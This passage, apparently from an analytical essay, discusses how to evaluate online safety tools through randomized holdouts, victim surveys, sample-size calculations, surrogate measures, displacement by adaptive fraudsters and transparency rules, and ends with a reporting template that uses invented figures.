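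The method also cannot separate the effects of two changes that happen at the same threshold. Facebook notified people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them. Grüning and Katsaros argue that this notice may explain why deletion improved people's later behavior and hiding did not. The results from their own filters, which also gave no notice, are consistent with that explanation. A platform could test it directly by notifying a random half of the people whose comments it hides.

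### Surveys of victims

Platforms can also survey people about harm they have experienced. Surveys can count harm that no classifier flagged and nobody reported, but they depend on people understanding the question, remembering correctly and being willing to answer. They also miss victims who never realize that someone has deceived them.

Arturo Bejar, who led user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019, has argued for surveying users about their experiences rather than measuring the prevalence of rule-breaking content. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience every week. Of those users, 1% reported the content, and 2% of those reports got it removed, which amounts to two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience. During his first period at the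 company, well over 90% of the problems users reported had not broken its rules, so even a perfect classifier for rule-breaking content would have missed most of them.

However, the 51% includes minor problems as well as serious harms. It seems to come from a 2021 survey in an internal presentation by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit. The survey covered 22 problems, including bullying and unwanted sexual advances but also too many ads and the app freezing. Each person was asked about five of them, and 51.6% had experienced at least one in the past week.

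Survey answers about a single problem are more useful, but they can still be badly wrong. The first estimate was that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, but Instagram's researchers later revised this to 13%, according to Bejar. An error that large would hide the effect of almost any safety tool if the company only compared one year's survey with the next.

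Instagram's survey had a better comparison because it put the same questions to people using the normal app and to a holdout group without the company's recent well-being features. If a badly worded question inflates both groups' answers equally, the difference between them can still be informative. People with the new features were significantly less likely to report seeing violent or disturbing images that bothered them, but more likely to worry about data privacy. The presentation's summary mentions no significant change in bullying or hate. Instagram asked the holdout group only about problems its teams were working on, so the survey could not detect side effects on other problems.

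Combining a random holdout with a survey is probably the best available design for harms that are common and that victims notice. Instagram chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, which is reasonable for a problem affecting 13% of teenagers but too small for one affecting 1 in 10,000.

### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is:

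n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of detecting an effect when there is none to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Suppose a fraud affects 1 in 10,000 customers a year, and a detector reduces it by 20%. Then p₁ is 0.0001, p₂ is 0.00008, and n is about 3.5 million customers per group. With 7 million customers in total, the bank would expect only about 353 victims in the group without the detector and 282 in the group with it.

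| Rate of harm without the tool | Reduction | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 350,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 42 million |
| 2 in 100 | 20% | 17,300 |

Low coverage makes the required sample much larger. If only 30% of all frauds pass through a detector and it prevents 20% of those, total fraud falls by 6%, and a study needs 42 million people in each group to detect that drop.

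Assigning whole communities also requires more people than assigning individuals, because members of a community tend to have similar outcomes. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in a community and r measures how alike their outcomes are. With 1,000 people per community and an r of 0.001, the trial must be about twice as large.

A trial needs fewer people if it includes only those for whom the tool would act. For example, a bank could warn a random half of the customers whose calls a detector flags. If 2% of flagged customers lose money without a warning, the bank would need 17,300 customers in each group to detect a 20% reduction. This would measure the effect of the warning, but not the frauds the detector missed or those that criminals never attempted because of the detector.

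### When a surrogate can be trusted

Few organizations can run trials on millions of people, so most will keep using surrogate measures such as blocked requests or views of harmful posts. Relying on surrogates can mislead, as a well-known example from medicine shows.

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress the extra beats. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, nobody knew whether the drugs also prevented deaths, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). Doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

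After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats in these patients, but the organizers stopped this part of the trial early because the drugs were killing people.

The extra heartbeats did predict death, so a strong correlation between a surrogate and a harm is not enough. The treatment also has to affect the harm mainly by changing the surrogate, without another effect that cancels the benefit. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by relying on its rate of bad replies about suicide. Having the chatbot end every conversation on the subject would lower that rate, but some users might lose the only place where they talked about their feelings.

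The best evidence for a surrogate comes from several trials that measured both the surrogate and the harm. If tools that reduced the surrogate more also reduced the harm more, a company can reasonably use the surrogate to judge small updates to the same kind of tool. Most online harms have no such set of trials. The Nextdoor trials show why they are needed, since a 95% fall in views of offensive posts would have been a poor predictor of how members behaved. Fewer views may still be worthwhile in themselves, because being insulted is unpleasant even if it doesn't change how someone behaves.

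Even a link that has been well tested in one group of people may not hold in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the CAST drugs, argues that doctors often extended the trial's results to heart patients unlike those who had taken part. Similarly, the German evidence that removing hateful posts reduced attacks on refugees could mislead a platform that applied it to, say, teenage bullying.

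### Withholding a safeguard

When nobody knows whether a safeguard works, withholding it from some people for a limited time may be no worse than giving it to everyone. In CAST, for example, the patients who went without the drugs fared better than those who took them. This partly answers the usual objection to a holdout, which is that it leaves some people unprotected.

The argument is much weaker when the benefit is obvious or the harm is irreversible. A platform should not leave up known child abuse images to see what happens. Stripe's deliberate errors are easier to accept because they cost money, which can be repaid. Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for them. But the shop normally bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment, so a company that runs such a test should reimburse the shops.

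A company can compare a new tool with its current one, or compare two responses to the same flag, such as a text message and a phone call from the bank. An independent committee can stop a trial early if one group is clearly doing worse, but it needs data on deaths or losses, not just scores.

Academic ethics boards may review experiments too late to protect users. Grüning and Katsaros report that Yale's board approved their two studies in May 2023 and October 2024, but Nextdoor had begun the trials in August 2022 and November 2023, so the board could not decide whether they should start. Hiding rude posts carries little risk, but a company could also begin testing a suicide safeguard before an ethics board approves the study.

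### Attackers who adapt

Fraudsters can make a trial misleading without changing their methods, by moving to customers who don't have the tool. Suppose a bank gives a detector to half its customers, and without it each half would have 100 victims. The detector stops 40 frauds, and those 40 fraudsters call customers in the other half and succeed. There are still 200 victims in total, but the bank counts 60 with the detector and 140 without it, and concludes that the detector cuts fraud by 57%.

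To test whether a detector prevents fraud or only moves it to other customers, a bank could give the detector to 20% of customers in some cities and 80% in others, then compare the total number of victims in each city. If the detector only moves fraud within a city, the totals will be similar. Fraud that moves to another city or bank would be harder to detect, so banks would have to share their counts.

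A small trial can also overstate a tool's benefit, because criminals have little reason to study a detector that covers 1% of customers, but evading it becomes worth the effort once it covers everyone. Ho and colleagues recommend testing a fixed defence against new attacks. Repeating the trial after the full launch, with the tool withheld from a small group of customers, would show whether the benefit lasts.

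Attackers do not cause every decline, however. Manapat describes a fraud model that does much worse after retraining, which people often attribute to fraudsters adapting. The bigger cause in this example is that the old model blocked most of the obvious fraud, so the new one had little of it to learn from. The random sample of payments that Stripe lets through also fixes this problem by giving the new model examples of fraud that the old one would have blocked.

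### What outsiders need to see

Companies hold nearly all the data these methods require. In 2020, Germany's government evaluated its law on removing hate speech but lacked the data to judge the quality of the platforms' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

Outsiders first need denominators, such as the number of accounts or messages the tool checked. They also need the tool's recall and false positive rate at the threshold in use, the sample sizes behind both figures, and a record of when the threshold or rules changed. Publishing the exact threshold could help attackers evade the tool, so a company might show it only to auditors and approved researchers.

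The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society and whether the companies' measures reduce them. Platforms must also notify users whose posts they remove or demote, which would make completely silent filters like Nextdoor's harder to use in Europe.

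The Act leaves large gaps. A platform might report only how many of its removals were mistaken, which would omit everything its software missed. Researchers with access to a platform's data could ask for the results of an experiment it has already run, but they could not make it run a new one. The Act also does not cover a bank's voice detector or a university's essay checker.

Bejar's proposal for social media is simpler. Companies would have to publish the share of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances each quarter, for example alongside their financial results. He thinks companies work on what they measure. A company could still choose the wording or sample to get a favorable result, so an outside body would have to run the survey or at least set the questions.

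### A reporting template

The table shows what a company could publish about a safety tool. It uses invented figures for a year-long trial of a bank's detector for cloned voices.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and population | Customers who lost money to impersonation fraud through any channel, with 3.6 million customers in each group |
| Coverage | The detector screened a call in 40% of these frauds |
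| Version and threshold | One version throughout, with the threshold fixed in advance and open to auditors |
| Errors in use | It flagged 108 of 144 fraudulent calls (recall 75%) and 5,000 of 5 million honest ones (false positive rate 0.1%), so precision was about 2% |
| Timing | 65 of the 108 correct warnings stopped the payment |
| Outcome with and without the tool | 295 victims with the detector and 360 without it, or 18% fewer (95% confidence interval: 4% to 30% fewer) |
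| Displacement | Victims at two other banks in the same cities, before and during the trial |
| Cost to honest users | 5,000 interrupted calls, and the number of urgent payments that arrived late |
| Changes and independence | Any change in the definition of fraud, who analysed the data, and the date of the next trial |
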